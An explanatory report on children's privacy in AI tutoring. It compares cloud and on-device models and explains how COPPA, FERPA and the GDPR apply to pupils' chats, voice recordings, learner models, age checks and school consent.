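# Children's privacy and data sovereignty in AI tutoring: the case for models that run on the pupil's own device

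## What an AI tutor does with a pupil's words

An AI tutor is software that uses a language model to explain, question and give feedback to a learner in conversation. Some products are built only for this, such as Khanmigo, from the non-profit Khan Academy. More often, pupils use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini as a tutor by asking it about their homework. In both cases, they type whatever seems relevant, including a good deal that a worksheet would not ask for. Where those words go depends mostly on which computer the model runs on.

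### The model and the machine it runs on

A language model is a large file of numbers. Its developer trains it with a program that works through an enormous amount of text, adjusting the numbers until the model predicts well how a piece of text continues. To use the finished model, another program converts the user's text into numbers, combines these with the numbers in the file, and calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. This process, called inference, takes a great deal of arithmetic and memory but does not change the file. A pupil's message can change the model only if the developer later decides to include it in the text for another round of training.

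Inference can run on any computer with enough memory. A cloud tutor runs it on a company's servers, which are computers that answer requests from other machines over a network. The pupil's tablet only takes input and displays replies, so the tutor can't answer unless the pupil's message is sent to the server. A local tutor stores the model file on the pupil's own device and uses the device's processor for the calculation, so it needs no network to answer. Local models are much smaller than the largest ones in data centres, and developers compress them further to make them fit. An app installed on a phone may still rely on a model on a server, as the ChatGPT app does.

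Whether a tutor requires an account is separate from whether it sends a pupil's words to a company. As Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) points out, a child can use ChatGPT without signing up, and the words still go to a company. Conversely, the maker of a tutor that runs on the pupil's own device can require a login even though the model doesn't need one.

### One message through a cloud tutor

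A twelve-year-old might type into a tutor on her school laptop, "I don't get fractions, I have dyscalculia and my mum is in hospital." She would have disclosed a gap in her maths, a learning disability that makes numbers hard to handle, and something about another person's health. Children do write such things. In the same survey by Common Sense Media, an American advocacy group, 57% of the 9- to 17-year-olds who use AI had asked it about their health or body, and 37% had used it to discuss feelings or personal problems.

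An AI tutor often comes from a small company that rents its model from a larger one. The details vary by product, but a pupil's words typically take the following route.

| Stage | What gets copied | Who holds the copy | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Name or school email, school, class, time, network address | The login provider (often Google or Microsoft) and the tutor company | To confirm who she is and find her earlier work |
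| App server | The full message, filed under her account | The tutor company | To show her the conversation again, track her progress and inform her teacher |
| Model provider | The message and everything the app server has attached to it | The company that runs the model | To compute the answer; often also, for a limited time, to investigate misuse |
| Safety filter | The message and the draft answer, with a further copy if the filter flags either | The tutor company, the model provider or a specialist firm | To catch signs of abuse or self-harm, and unsuitable answers |
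| Logs | Times, account numbers, network addresses, errors, sometimes the message itself | Each company whose servers handled the request | To repair faults, trace attacks and work out bills |
| Analytics | Events, such as "opened fractions, left after four minutes" | The tutor company and often an outside analytics firm | To see which features pupils use |
| Subcontractors | Anything from one support ticket to the whole database | Hosting, backup, email and help-desk firms | To do the work the tutor company hired them for |

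The app server, the machine that runs the tutor company's own program, adds to the pupil's message before sending it to the model. The model retains nothing between requests, so the app server usually sends the whole conversation again each time the pupil writes. If she asks ten more questions about denominators, the sentence about the hospital is sent ten more times. The app server also attaches instructions on how to teach, and often notes from the learner model, which is the tutor's record of what a pupil knows, gets wrong and has practised. A conscientious designer might well want the word "dyscalculia" in that record, since it ought to change how the tutor explains things. School material can be included too. In a notice of 4 August, Google (2026) described starter prompts for pupils that add the assignment's title, instructions and curriculum materials to what Gemini receives.

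The tutor company then sends all this to the model provider through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one company's program can request something from another's, in this case a reply to a text. The tutor company can replace the girl's name with a code, but the provider still receives the sentence, which may fit only one twelve-year-old at her school.

The safety filter is often a second, smaller model that scores both the pupil's messages and the tutor's replies for signs of danger. If the company has tuned it to notice distress, it could easily flag a girl's message about her mother being in hospital. The software then puts a copy in a queue, and a person at the company or the school reads it. Some tutors let teachers read chats that haven't been flagged. Google's Guided Learning, for example, is a mode of Gemini that asks questions and explains step by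 step before it gives an answer. When teachers assign it in Google Classroom, they can read the pupils' chats, according to *Google will switch off Gemini for school students unless schools opt in* (Constantin, 2026). Many parents would want teachers to have this access, but the girl may not have had her teacher in mind when she wrote.

A log is a file to which software adds a line for every event. A well-kept log holds only times and error codes, but developers tracing a fault sometimes record whole requests. The pupil's message then sits in a file that nobody at the company thinks of as a pupil's record. Analytics data rarely include the text, though an event such as "switched on dyscalculia settings" discloses much the same fact. Subcontractors, the firms that a company hires to do part of its work, have subcontractors of their own, and most of them keep backups. The number of copies matters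 when someone breaks in or a parent asks for deletion.

Contracts can narrow the purposes in the table's last column. In September 2026 Microsoft reached a binding agreement on AI in schools with the American Federation of Teachers, a union. Gecker (2026) reported in *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* that Microsoft will not train AI systems on student data, apart from a narrow exception for data that could help protect students, and will not sell the data or use them for advertising or product development. In December, Keierleber noted in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that Anthropic had adopted the same standards. These promises cover what a company does with its copy of a pupil's words, but a cloud tutor still has to make that copy to answer the pupil.

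It is unclear how much of this pupils understand. Gecker describes them as often unaware of where their conversations end up, but 71% of the children Common Sense Media surveyed in March 2026 correctly thought that chatbots might use what people tell them for training, though only 24% were sure of it. Children who know about training may still not know about the analytics firm and the help desk.

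### The same message through a local tutor

The girl types the same sentence. The app passes it to the model on her laptop, and the laptop's processor computes the answer that appears on her screen. No login provider, app server or model provider is involved, so the exchange also works with the wifi off.

The laptop still makes copies of what she types. It holds the text in memory during inference, and to resume tomorrow where she stopped, the app has to save the conversation, and perhaps a learner model, to the laptop's storage. Anyone who can unlock the laptop then has access to those files. At home that may be a parent, or a brother who has watched her type the passcode. On a school laptop it may include the IT staff who manage the machine. A safety filter can also run on the device, but if it flags the line about the hospital, no adult will hear of it unless the app sends an alert off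 the device.

A tutor whose model runs on the pupil's laptop can still send data elsewhere. The laptop's backup service may upload the chat history to cloud storage. The app may send usage and error reports, known as telemetry, to its maker, and a tutor that can look things up on the web has to send its searches off the device. None of this is needed to teach fractions, and a developer can leave all of it out. But an app that does all of these things is still a local tutor, because "local" describes only where the model runs.

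### How many pupils, and how the tutor reaches them

The fullest recent counts are American. Common Sense Media found that 67% of its 1,204 respondents had used a chatbot, as had 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds, the invented pupil's age group. Of the children in that group who use AI, 74% had used it for schoolwork, and 12% did so every day. Those figures run high because the survey counted the AI summaries above search results as AI. RAND, a research institute, asked specifically about homework. K-12 Dive reports that the share of students using AI for it rose between May and December 2025 from 30% to 46% in middle school (roughly ages 11 to 14) and from 49% to 63% in high school. *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More and Encourage Their Children to Do the Same* (Diliberti, 2026) compared RAND's 2025 and 2026 surveys and found that use among parents and teenagers was still rising fast and differed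 by family income.

Few of these pupils use a product designed as a tutor. A second survey, Common Sense Media's *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026), asked 1,017 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May. Seventy per cent used AI for schoolwork. Of those, 68% used general tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini and 14% used tutors such as Khanmigo, which makes about one American teenager in ten. Among those who used AI for schoolwork, 44% had run into a block on a school network or device, and 59% of those who had then switched to a personal device to get around it. So about a quarter of these pupils have at some point taken their schoolwork to an AI tool outside the school's control, which should worry any school that relies on its own contracts to protect pupils.

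Schools also give pupils access to AI tutors. Many teachers set and collect work through Google Classroom, which Google says has 150 million teachers and students as users worldwide. Until August 2026, the company kept Gemini in Classroom, the version of its chatbot inside that software, from students under 18. On 10 August it began opening the feature to all ages, on by default. According to Google's notice, the change reached only pupils whose schools already allowed them the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook, a companion study tool, and the feature stayed off where an administrator had switched it off for students. *Google promises to stop doing students' homework for them* (Meltzer, 2026) describes a broader change, reporting that Google had turned on Gemini for all students and caught many districts off guard. Schools had been able to give Gemini to pupils aged 13 and over since 2024, with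 a promise from Google not to train on their chats, as THE Journal's *Google Brings Gemini AI to Teens in the Classroom* (2024) reported, but the August change put the chatbot in the same software as the assignments for a great many children.

New York City responded in September by suspending pupils' use of AI tools in elementary and middle schools for a year, and Los Angeles restricted it at all ages. On 3 November Google said it would reverse the default, so that Gemini stays off for school pupils until an administrator turns it on. McNeal (2026) reported in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* that the change would come in 2027, so the August setting stays in place for now. Under the change, schools that refuse the AI features lose Google Search on pupils' accounts. Keierleber reported that thirty-nine Democrats in Washington have asked federal regulators to investigate.

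### The laws, and the question

This report refers to three laws throughout. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers commercial online services that collect personal information from children under 13, so it would protect the girl in the example for less than another year. The US Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) governs education records that schools hold or that others hold for them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the handling of personal data, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable person of any age.

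All three developed around organisations that collect and keep information about people, and every row of the table above includes one. Advocates of local tutors propose to keep pupils' messages from all of these organisations. If a message never leaves the laptop, no model provider can retain it, no analytics firm can combine it with other data, and no foreign court can order a company to hand it over. The question is which problems with AI tutors disappear when nothing is sent, and which remain.

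## Personal data and accounts: what identifies a pupil

COPPA, FERPA and the GDPR protect a record only if someone can connect it with a particular person. A tutor's record of a pupil has three layers. The first is the identifiers that single her out, such as her name, school email and device number. The second is what she says, including her questions, her answers and remarks like the one about her mother in hospital. The third is what the system infers, which is mostly the learner model, for instance an estimate that she adds denominators when she shouldn't. European law covers all three layers as long as someone can trace them to her. COPPA covers a list of identifiers, and the rest of the record when a company keeps it together with one of them.

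### The European definition

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under Article 4(1), a person is identifiable if someone could pick her out, directly or indirectly, from a name, a number, location data, an online identifier, or facts about her body, mind, finances, culture or social life. The information does not have to be private. A misspelt word is personal data if it relates to a child whom someone could identify, just as a diagnosis is, although Article 9 sets stricter rules for health information.

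Recital 26, part of the explanatory text before the articles, gives the test for "identifiable". The test covers every means that the controller (the party that decides why and how to use the data) or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, including singling her out from a group. Mondaq's *Major contributions by the CJEU on the concepts of pseudonymisation* lists cost, time required and available technology among the factors for judging what is reasonably likely. A set of old chats could therefore become personal data just because software for matching text to authors has become cheaper.

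Information is anonymous, and the GDPR doesn't apply to it, if nobody is reasonably likely to trace it to a person. Pseudonymous data fall between named and anonymous data. Suppose a school replaces the names in a spreadsheet with codes and locks away the list that matches them. A stranger with the spreadsheet sees only codes, but the school can look up the names. If the school shreds the list, the spreadsheet may become anonymous, but only if no row describes a child so closely that a teacher would recognise her.

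In September 2025, the EU Court of Justice addressed whether coded data are still personal data for someone who doesn't have the list linking the codes to people. The case, *EDPS v SRB*, involved the Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks. The SRB had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español to comment on a preliminary decision about compensation. It passed some of the comments, in coded form, to the consultancy Deloitte without having told the people who wrote them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle data, found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform them.

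According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a personal opinion relates to its author because it expresses that person's thinking, and a regulator need not examine its content or effects to establish this. The Court also held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone. If the coding really does stop a recipient from identifying anybody, the data may not be personal for that recipient. A case note in the Global Privacy Law Review, *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, calls this the "relative" approach. But the duty to inform people depends on whether the organisation collecting the data can identify them at the time of collection. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) therefore owed the commenters that information whether or not Deloitte, which received the coded comments, could identify them. The case arose under a separate regulation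 for EU institutions, but the findings also apply to the GDPR because its definition of personal data is essentially the same, as Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) points out.

A tutor company that replaces a pupil's name with a code before sending her message to a model provider is in much the same position as the SRB. The company can look up the code, so the message is still personal data for the company, and it has to tell pupils that it passes their messages on. For the provider, the message is personal data only if the provider has a realistic way of finding out who the pupil is. It may well have one, since a child can easily type her first name, her school and her football team in a single evening.

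In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data in Article 4(1), as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the proposal would mean that data did not necessarily count as personal even if someone could use them to identify an individual. Data-protection regulators objected, and the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". In October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed a negotiating position that keeps the current definition. It would add wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Talks can't begin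 until the European Parliament settles its own position. The campaign group noyb's *Ranking* (2026) covers more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament have tabled on the GDPR and the related e-privacy rules. For now the existing text and the 2025 ruling apply.

### The American list

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) writes and enforces the rule that implements COPPA. The current text, in the eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, defines personal information as individually identifiable information collected online and lists eleven kinds. Most are kinds a parent would expect, such as a full name, a home address, a telephone number, a passport number, or a photograph or recording of the child.

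A persistent identifier also counts as personal information, even without a name. This is a code that can be used to recognise a user over time and across different websites or services, such as a number in a cookie, a device's serial number or an IP address. A cloud tutor needs an IP address to send its replies to, so a commercial one aimed at children under 13 handles personal information from the first message.

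However, an operator, the company that runs the service and collects the information, doesn't need a parent's consent to collect a persistent identifier if it collects no other personal information and uses the identifier only for internal operations. These include keeping the service running and secure, recognising users who log in and personalising content. The operator may not use the identifier to target the child with behavioural advertising or to build a profile of her for other purposes.

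The last item on the list is a catch-all for information about the child or her parents that an operator collects from her online and combines with any of the other identifiers. "My mum is in hospital" doesn't identify anyone by itself, but it becomes personal information once the operator stores it with an email address or device number. On the rule's wording, the exception for internal operations then no longer applies, because the operator holds more than an identifier. A children's homework chatbot that has no accounts but links stored conversations to a cookie would therefore probably need parents' consent. A multiplication game could probably do without consent if it remembers only which screen a device last opened.

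The amendments in the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) added biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints, voiceprints and facial templates, to the definition of personal information. Most companies had to comply by April 2026. Some companies wanted the definition to cover only identifiers that an operator uses to recognise people. The FTC kept the broader wording, which covers identifiers that "can be used" this way, partly because it thought the narrower wording might encourage companies to collect sensitive data for later use. A user name still counts by itself only if it lets someone contact the child. The FTC did not widen this rule because it reasoned that treating every invented user name as personal information would lead services that collect no personal details today to start collecting them so that they could ask parents for consent.

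### A transcript with the name removed

Suppose the tutor company deletes the girl's name, email and account number from her conversation and passes the rest to a researcher. The transcript still records that she has dyscalculia and that her mother is in hospital. In a school of 600 pupils with five equal year groups, 120 are in her year. If one pupil in twenty has dyscalculia, about six of those 120 have it. Probably only one of the six has a mother in hospital that week, so her teacher would recognise her at once.

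Under the GDPR, the transcript remains personal data for the tutor company as long as the company keeps the original. Whether it is personal data for the researcher depends on what else the researcher has or could easily get. FERPA's test for education records is whether a reasonable person in the school community, without personal knowledge of the circumstances, could identify the pupil with reasonable certainty. COPPA protects the pupil least here. Its catch-all covers other information only when it is combined with a listed identifier, and all of those have been removed, though the general phrase "individually identifiable" leaves some room for argument.

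Removing names from transcripts is hard. Children misspell names and use nicknames, and some names, such as Grace and Will, are also ordinary words. Maths transcripts also contain the names of invented people in word problems, so a filter that deletes every name damages the exercises. If a filter catches 95% of names and its errors are independent, a transcript containing ten names has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of retaining at least one. In practice, a filter that doesn't recognise an unusual name may miss it every time, so that child's name could remain throughout their transcripts even if most other transcripts contain no missed names.

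Text can identify its author even with no account name attached. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each user's name. Reporters at the New York Times soon traced one number to a 62-year-old woman in Georgia, using her searches for local services and for people who shared her surname. Language models have since made this kind of inference much cheaper. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich collected comments from 520 Reddit profiles, labelled the profiles by hand with attributes such as the writer's age, sex, location and occupation, and asked several models to infer these from the text. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. The models could still infer a good deal from comments that had been through a commercial anonymisation tool.

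Neither case involved tutoring, and a child's questions about fractions may reveal less than years of Reddit posts. Guessing someone's age and city also doesn't reveal her name. But a person with a class list needs only a few correct guesses to narrow it to one pupil, and current models are far more capable than GPT-4. Recital 26 makes the available technology part of the legal test, so a company that judged its transcripts anonymous in 2023 would have to reassess them.

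### A recording from a reading tutor

An AI reading tutor records a child reading aloud and marks the words she stumbles over. Deleting her name from the file name does little to hide her identity, because anyone who knows her can recognise her voice. COPPA treats an audio file of a child's voice as personal information even on its own.

The rule has an exception for services that answer spoken requests. The operator needs no prior parental consent if it collects the audio and no other personal information, uses it only to respond to the child's specific request, doesn't disclose it and deletes it immediately afterwards. A tutor that marks a spoken sentence and then deletes the audio could qualify, but not if it keeps recordings so that a teacher can hear the child's progress or uses them to improve its speech recognition. As the rule is worded, filing the audio under a pupil's account also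 rules out the exception.

A company can also calculate a voiceprint, a numerical description of a voice that lets software recognise the speaker, and this is one of the biometric identifiers that the FTC added. Some companies asked for a general exception for biometric data that they delete promptly. The FTC refused, partly because a security breach can expose even data held only briefly. The FTC had also proposed to cover all "data derived from voice data", but dropped the phrase after companies, including makers of educational products, objected. A child's reading speed or the list of words she misread is therefore not biometric, though it becomes personal information under the catch-all once the operator links it to an identifier.

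Under the GDPR, a recording of a pupil's voice is ordinary personal data. It becomes biometric data only when someone applies technical processing that allows or confirms the unique identification of the speaker. Even without that processing, the recording can be sensitive, because anyone who plays it can hear whether the pupil stammers.

### A list of wrong answers

A pupil's answer is personal data in Europe if it is stored under a code that the tutor company can match to the pupil. This is true even of a mistake that thousands of children make, such as "3/4 + 1/2 = 4/6". The Court of Justice decided much the same point in 2017 in *Nowak*, a case brought by a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The Court held that his written answers were personal data because they reflected his knowledge and way of thinking. It didn't matter whether the examiner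 could tell whose script it was, since the body that ran the exam could.

The Court also held that the examiner's comments were personal data about the candidate. Burges Salmon's *Pseudonymised data* notes, in its discussion of the SRB ruling, that they related to the examiner too, as their author. A learner model likewise records a judgement about what a pupil knows, so it is hard to see how a tutor company could keep one under her account and exclude it from the GDPR. The pupil can ask to see it and dispute errors in it. *Nowak* sensibly limits the right to correct errors. A candidate can't use it to change his wrong answers after the exam, but he can use it if the examiners have mixed up his script with somebody else's. Similarly, a pupil could have her learner model corrected if it included answers her brother gave under her login.

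The American position on inferences is less settled. A consumer group asked the FTC to state that information inferred about a child is information "concerning the child", and several companies asked it to state the opposite. The FTC didn't change the wording, explaining that COPPA covers information collected from a child, so inferences that a company draws from other sources fall outside it. A learner model draws on the child's own answers, so this explanation doesn't exclude it, but the FTC didn't say that COPPA covers it. COPPA does cover the answers themselves once the operator links them to the child's account.

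If nobody has kept a code that links answers to a pupil, one wrong answer is anonymous, but a long list of answers may not be. Forty questions marked right or wrong allow 2⁴⁰ patterns, about a trillion. Real answers are far from random, so many fewer patterns occur, but a full list could still be unique within a school. Someone who has the same results with names, perhaps in a teacher's mark book, could then match the list to the pupil. For research, a company can publish counts instead, such as how many pupils added the denominators.

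### What an account does

An account is a record on a company's server that a pupil opens by logging in. It combines several jobs that a tutor could handle separately. A profile, which is a set of files on the pupil's device, can do some of them.

| Job | Does it need a server? | What a profile on the device can do |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the pupil | Only if she uses several devices | Show a nickname or picture to choose from, with a passcode |
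| Saving progress | Only to reach other devices automatically or to survive a lost laptop | Keep the learner model and past chats in a file that she can copy |
| Adjusting to her age | No | Store a year group that a parent or teacher enters once |
| Class lists and teachers' reports | Usually, because the teacher works on another machine | Produce a file or a screen that she can show the teacher |
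| Billing | Yes, to take the payment | Accept a licence that a parent or school has bought, without the pupil's name |

Most jobs that require a server arise because a second person or device is involved. A child who practises fractions on one laptop at home needs none of them. A class that shares a trolley of tablets is a harder case, since a pupil may get a different tablet each week and her progress stays on the last one. The school could number the tablets and give each child the same one every time, or store the profiles on its own machine.

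Even where a server is necessary, it doesn't always need the pupil's identity. Saving progress requires a code that stays the same between lessons, and the school can keep the list matching codes to names. Some school authorities already issue pseudonymous logins for this purpose. Companies often ask for an email address anyway, so they can reset forgotten passwords and contact the user. COPPA counts an email address as personal information, under the category of online contact information, and everything stored with it becomes personal information too.

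Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller that doesn't need to identify people for its own purposes need not collect or keep extra information just to comply with the regulation. If it can show that it is unable to identify someone, that person's rights to see, correct and delete data mostly don't apply, unless she supplies enough information for the controller to find her record. A tutor without accounts therefore doesn't have to create them just to answer requests from pupils. But a pupil who wants a chat deleted may be unable to prove it was hers. If her profile were on her own device, she could delete the chat herself.

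### The age-check problem

Rules that protect children can require a service to find out which users are children. Under COPPA, a service that targets children as its primary audience must treat every user as a child, so it doesn't need to ask their age. A "mixed audience" service, which is directed to children but doesn't target them as its primary audience, may ask visitors their age before it collects personal information and then apply the rule only to those who say they are under 13. It must ask neutrally, without a preset age or a hint that being older would be more convenient. Most chatbots present themselves as general-audience services, which come under COPPA only once they actually know that a particular user is under 13.

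A child can get past a question about her date of birth by lying. More reliable methods include estimating age from a photograph of her face, checking an identity document and inferring age from how someone uses the service. But these may collect personal information from a child before the company knows it needs to ask a parent. Pillsbury, a law firm, calls this somewhat paradoxical, because a tool meant to protect children could itself trigger COPPA's duties. When it amended the COPPA rule in 2025, the FTC said it was not creating an exception for photographs taken to estimate age. A service that uses these methods also has to check adults in order to identify the children.

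The FTC took a different approach in February 2026, when it announced in its COPPA enforcement policy statement that it would not act against mixed-audience and general-audience services that collect personal information without parental consent to determine a user's age. To qualify, a service must use the information only for that purpose, delete it promptly and protect it in the meantime. It must describe the practice in its privacy policy, take reasonable steps to choose a method likely to be accurate, and comply with the rest of COPPA. It may pass the information only to firms that it has reason to think can keep it secure and that promise in writing to follow the same limits.

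The FTC adopted the statement by two votes to none and plans to review the rule. Until then the rule's text is unchanged, and the statement is a promise about enforcement that the agency can withdraw. The statement doesn't help a tutor aimed mainly at young children, which must treat all its users as children anyway. A general chatbot benefits more, but if the age check finds that a user is 11, the company now knows she is a child and must get a parent's consent before collecting anything more, unless an exception applies.

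Services in Europe may still have to check a pupil's age despite Article 11 of the GDPR, which excuses a controller from identifying people solely to comply with the GDPR. A duty to check ages may come from another law, and a service that relies on a child's own consent has to know whether she is old enough to give it. But a service can establish an age range without establishing an identity. A parent's device or an app store could send a tutor only the range "under 13". In 2025 the FTC said that age information from a reliable third-party platform is not personal information under COPPA, because the operator hasn't collected it from the child. A tutor that runs on the pupil's laptop could use that range to choose its vocabulary and safety filter without sending her age to anyone.

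## Consent: who can agree on a child's behalf

When a child uses an AI tutor at school, an administrator or teacher often agrees to it instead of a parent, whom COPPA normally requires a company to ask. Her parents may hear about it later or not at all.

Consent is permission that makes an act acceptable when it would otherwise wrong someone, as when a patient agrees to an operation. Doctors, lawyers and philosophers worked out its conditions mostly in medicine. The person must be competent to decide, have the relevant information, be free to refuse and be able to change her mind later.

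### A tutor that the school makes compulsory

Suppose the girl with dyscalculia goes to a school that sets all its fractions homework in a cloud tutor and counts it towards her mark. At twelve, she can understand that a company will keep what she types, but she is less able to judge how its record of her disability might affect her at twenty. Few adults could judge that well either. The law mostly sets an age below which a parent decides, rather than assessing each child's maturity. Paediatricians often also ask a child who is too young to consent for her assent, meaning her own agreement alongside her parents'. COPPA, FERPA and the GDPR don't require tutor companies to do the same.

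To decide well, a parent needs to know which companies receive the child's messages, what each may do with them and for how long. The tutor company can list all this when the parent signs, but it may later switch to another model provider. A notice describing every subcontractor would also be longer than most parents are willing to read. A teacher who picks the tutor in their spare time is not much better informed.

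Compulsion undermines consent mainly by limiting the freedom to refuse. If refusing means a zero for homework, a parent's signature shows only that she doesn't want her daughter to get a zero. The school can fix this by offering another way to do the same work for the same marks, provided the alternative is good enough. A child who gets a photocopied sheet while her classmates get instant feedback is at a disadvantage because her parents refused, and she may have to explain their refusal to her friends.

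If consent is withdrawn, the school can close the girl's account at once, but no company can readily remove her messages from a model already trained on them. A school can therefore partly meet most of these conditions, but consent to a compulsory tutor with no alternative is not freely given. Much of the law on schools deals with this by letting someone other than the parent decide, or by not relying on consent at all.

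### What COPPA asks of parents

COPPA puts the decision with parents. Before an operator collects, uses or discloses personal information from a child under 13, it must notify the parent and obtain "verifiable parental consent". The method must be reasonably likely, given the available technology, to reach the parent rather than the child. An operator can ask for a signed form, a card payment, a call to trained staff or an identity document. The 2025 amendments added a method that compares the parent's face with the photo on an identity document. Afterwards, the parent can review what the operator has collected, have it deleted and forbid further collection. The operator also can't require a child to provide more personal information than is reasonably needed to take part in an activity.

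A parent can agree to a tutor and still refuse to let the company pass her child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. Since the amendments, the operator needs separate consent for any other disclosure. A firm does not count as a third party if it only supports the service's internal operations and uses the information for nothing else. A model provider that answers a pupil's question about fractions and then deletes the message would probably meet both conditions.

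In the explanation it published with the amendments, the FTC said that disclosing a child's information to a third party to train or develop AI is not integral to a service. If a tutoring company's model provider wants to train on pupils' chats, the company must therefore ask parents for separate consent, and parents can refuse without their child losing access to the tutor.

The separate question covers only disclosure to third parties. A company that runs both the chatbot and the model, and trains on the chats itself, makes no such disclosure. It must still describe the training in its notice to parents, but the rule doesn't require it to let them accept the chatbot and decline the training. The protection is therefore weakest for children under 13 who use general chatbots from large developers.

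### When the school agrees in the parents' place

COPPA contains no provision on schools giving consent, but the FTC has long accepted in its guidance that a school may agree on parents' behalf, an arrangement known as school authorisation. The company must give the school the same notice it would give parents, and may use the information only for the school's educational purposes, not for any other commercial purpose. The FTC recommends that the school or district, rather than an individual teacher, make the decision.

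In January 2024 the FTC proposed to write school authorisation into the COPPA rule. A company would have needed a written agreement with the school, and could have used pupils' information to operate and improve the service the school had chosen. The final amendments left these provisions out. The Federal Trade Commission (2025) explained that it didn't want to adopt rules that might conflict with the US Department of Education's planned changes to its FERPA regulations, including those on disclosure without consent. It said it would keep enforcing COPPA in education under its existing guidance.

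Schools and tutor companies therefore work under a new rule but rely on an older exception that appears only in guidance. Guidance doesn't bind a court, and the FTC can change it more easily than it can change a rule. The guidance also leaves room for argument about whether product improvement counts as an educational use. A tutor company that studies pupils' wrong answers to write better hints for their school is using the data for education, but the same study also helps it sell the tutor to other schools.

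The FTC tested the limits of school authorisation in its 2023 case against Edmodo, which ran virtual classrooms where teachers could post work and message pupils. According to the FTC's complaint, Edmodo collected names, email addresses, dates of birth and persistent identifiers from children under 13, and used some of this information for advertising. It relied on schools and teachers to authorise the collection, but told them too little about it. Its terms of service made schools and teachers solely responsible for complying with COPPA, which included getting parents' consent.

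The FTC said schools couldn't authorise Edmodo's collection of children's information on parents' behalf, because the company used it for advertising as well as teaching. It also said that passing the legal duty to teachers through the terms of service was itself an unfair practice, since teachers had no reason to suspect they had taken on a company's obligations under federal law. The order barred Edmodo from leaving its COPPA duties to schools and from using children's information for advertising. It also imposed a $6 million penalty, which the FTC suspended because the company couldn't pay.

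Because Edmodo settled, no court ruled on the FTC's reasoning. The company had already closed its American service by then. The case still shows how the FTC reads its guidance. A tutor company may ask a school to consent in place of parents, but the company itself must explain its data practices to the school, and a clause that makes the teacher responsible won't protect the company.

### FERPA and the "school official"

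FERPA, which Congress passed in 1974, also starts from parents' consent. A school that receives money from the Department of Education needs a parent's written consent before it discloses identifiable information from a pupil's education records. The right to consent passes to the pupil when she turns 18. The law has several exceptions, and schools that use AI tutors rely mostly on the one for "school officials".

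A company can count as a school official only if it does work for which the school would otherwise use its own employees and has a legitimate educational interest in the records. The school must also keep direct control over how the company uses and maintains the records, and the company can't pass them on or use them for another purpose without permission. The school must state its criteria for treating someone as a school official in its annual notice to parents, but it doesn't have to name the tutoring company, ask for parents' consent or let them opt out.

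Direct control is the condition an AI tutor may not meet. A district can write its own contract with a small firm, but a teacher who accepts a chatbot's standard terms controls very little. If the school has no agreement with the company, the chats may not be education records, because nobody is keeping them for the school. A pupil's homework conversation with a free chatbot could then fall outside the law that parents might expect to cover it.

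FERPA is also weakly enforced. In *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), the Supreme Court held that individuals can't sue to enforce its rules on disclosure. The Department of Education can withdraw a school's funding, but in the law's first fifty years it never did. A tutoring company that qualifies as a school official under FERPA still needs consent under COPPA if its pupils are under 13, either from parents or from the school on their behalf.

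### Why European schools seldom ask for consent

Consent is one of six legal bases for using personal data under Article 6 of the GDPR. It must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. When an online service is offered directly to a child and relies on consent, Article 8 allows the child to consent alone from the age of 16, or from a lower age set by the country, which can't be below 13. Belgium chose 13, Italy 14 and France 15, while Germany and Ireland kept 16. For younger children, a parent must give or authorise the consent, and the service must make reasonable efforts to verify this.

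A 15-year-old who signs up for a chatbot at home may therefore need her mother's agreement in Berlin but not in Paris. When her school sets work in the same chatbot, Article 8 of the GDPR usually doesn't matter, because a public school can rely on Article 6(1)(e) instead of consent. That article allows processing that is necessary for a task in the public interest, which includes teaching the curriculum where national law gives schools that task. The school is then the controller, and the tutor company is normally its processor, handling the data on the school's behalf.

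Regulators have good reason to discourage schools from asking for consent. Under Recital 43 of the GDPR, consent is unlikely to be free where there is a clear imbalance between the person and a public authority. In 2019 Sweden's data-protection authority applied this to a secondary school in Skellefteå that had tested facial recognition on 22 pupils to take attendance. The school had asked for consent, but the authority found it invalid because pupils depend on their school, and fined the municipality 200,000 kronor. Pupils would presumably find it harder to refuse a tutor that marks their homework all year than a three-week trial.

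Relying on public task as the legal basis is more honest than asking for consent that nobody can refuse, but it gives parents less power. Although they can object under Article 21, they have no veto, because the school can continue if it shows compelling grounds that override the child's interests. The school must show that the processing is necessary for teaching, which is harder if the tutor stores every conversation indefinitely than if it stores only progress. It also needs a further ground under Article 9 to process health information, such as a note in the learner model that a pupil has dyscalculia.

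The public task is also limited to what the school does for teaching. In January 2024 the Danish data-protection authority ordered 53 municipalities to change how their schools used Google's Chromebooks and classroom software. It found that Danish school law allowed the municipalities to use pupils' data for teaching but not to pass it to Google for maintaining and improving Google's products. A tutor company that wants to train its next model on pupils' chats likewise needs its own legal basis.

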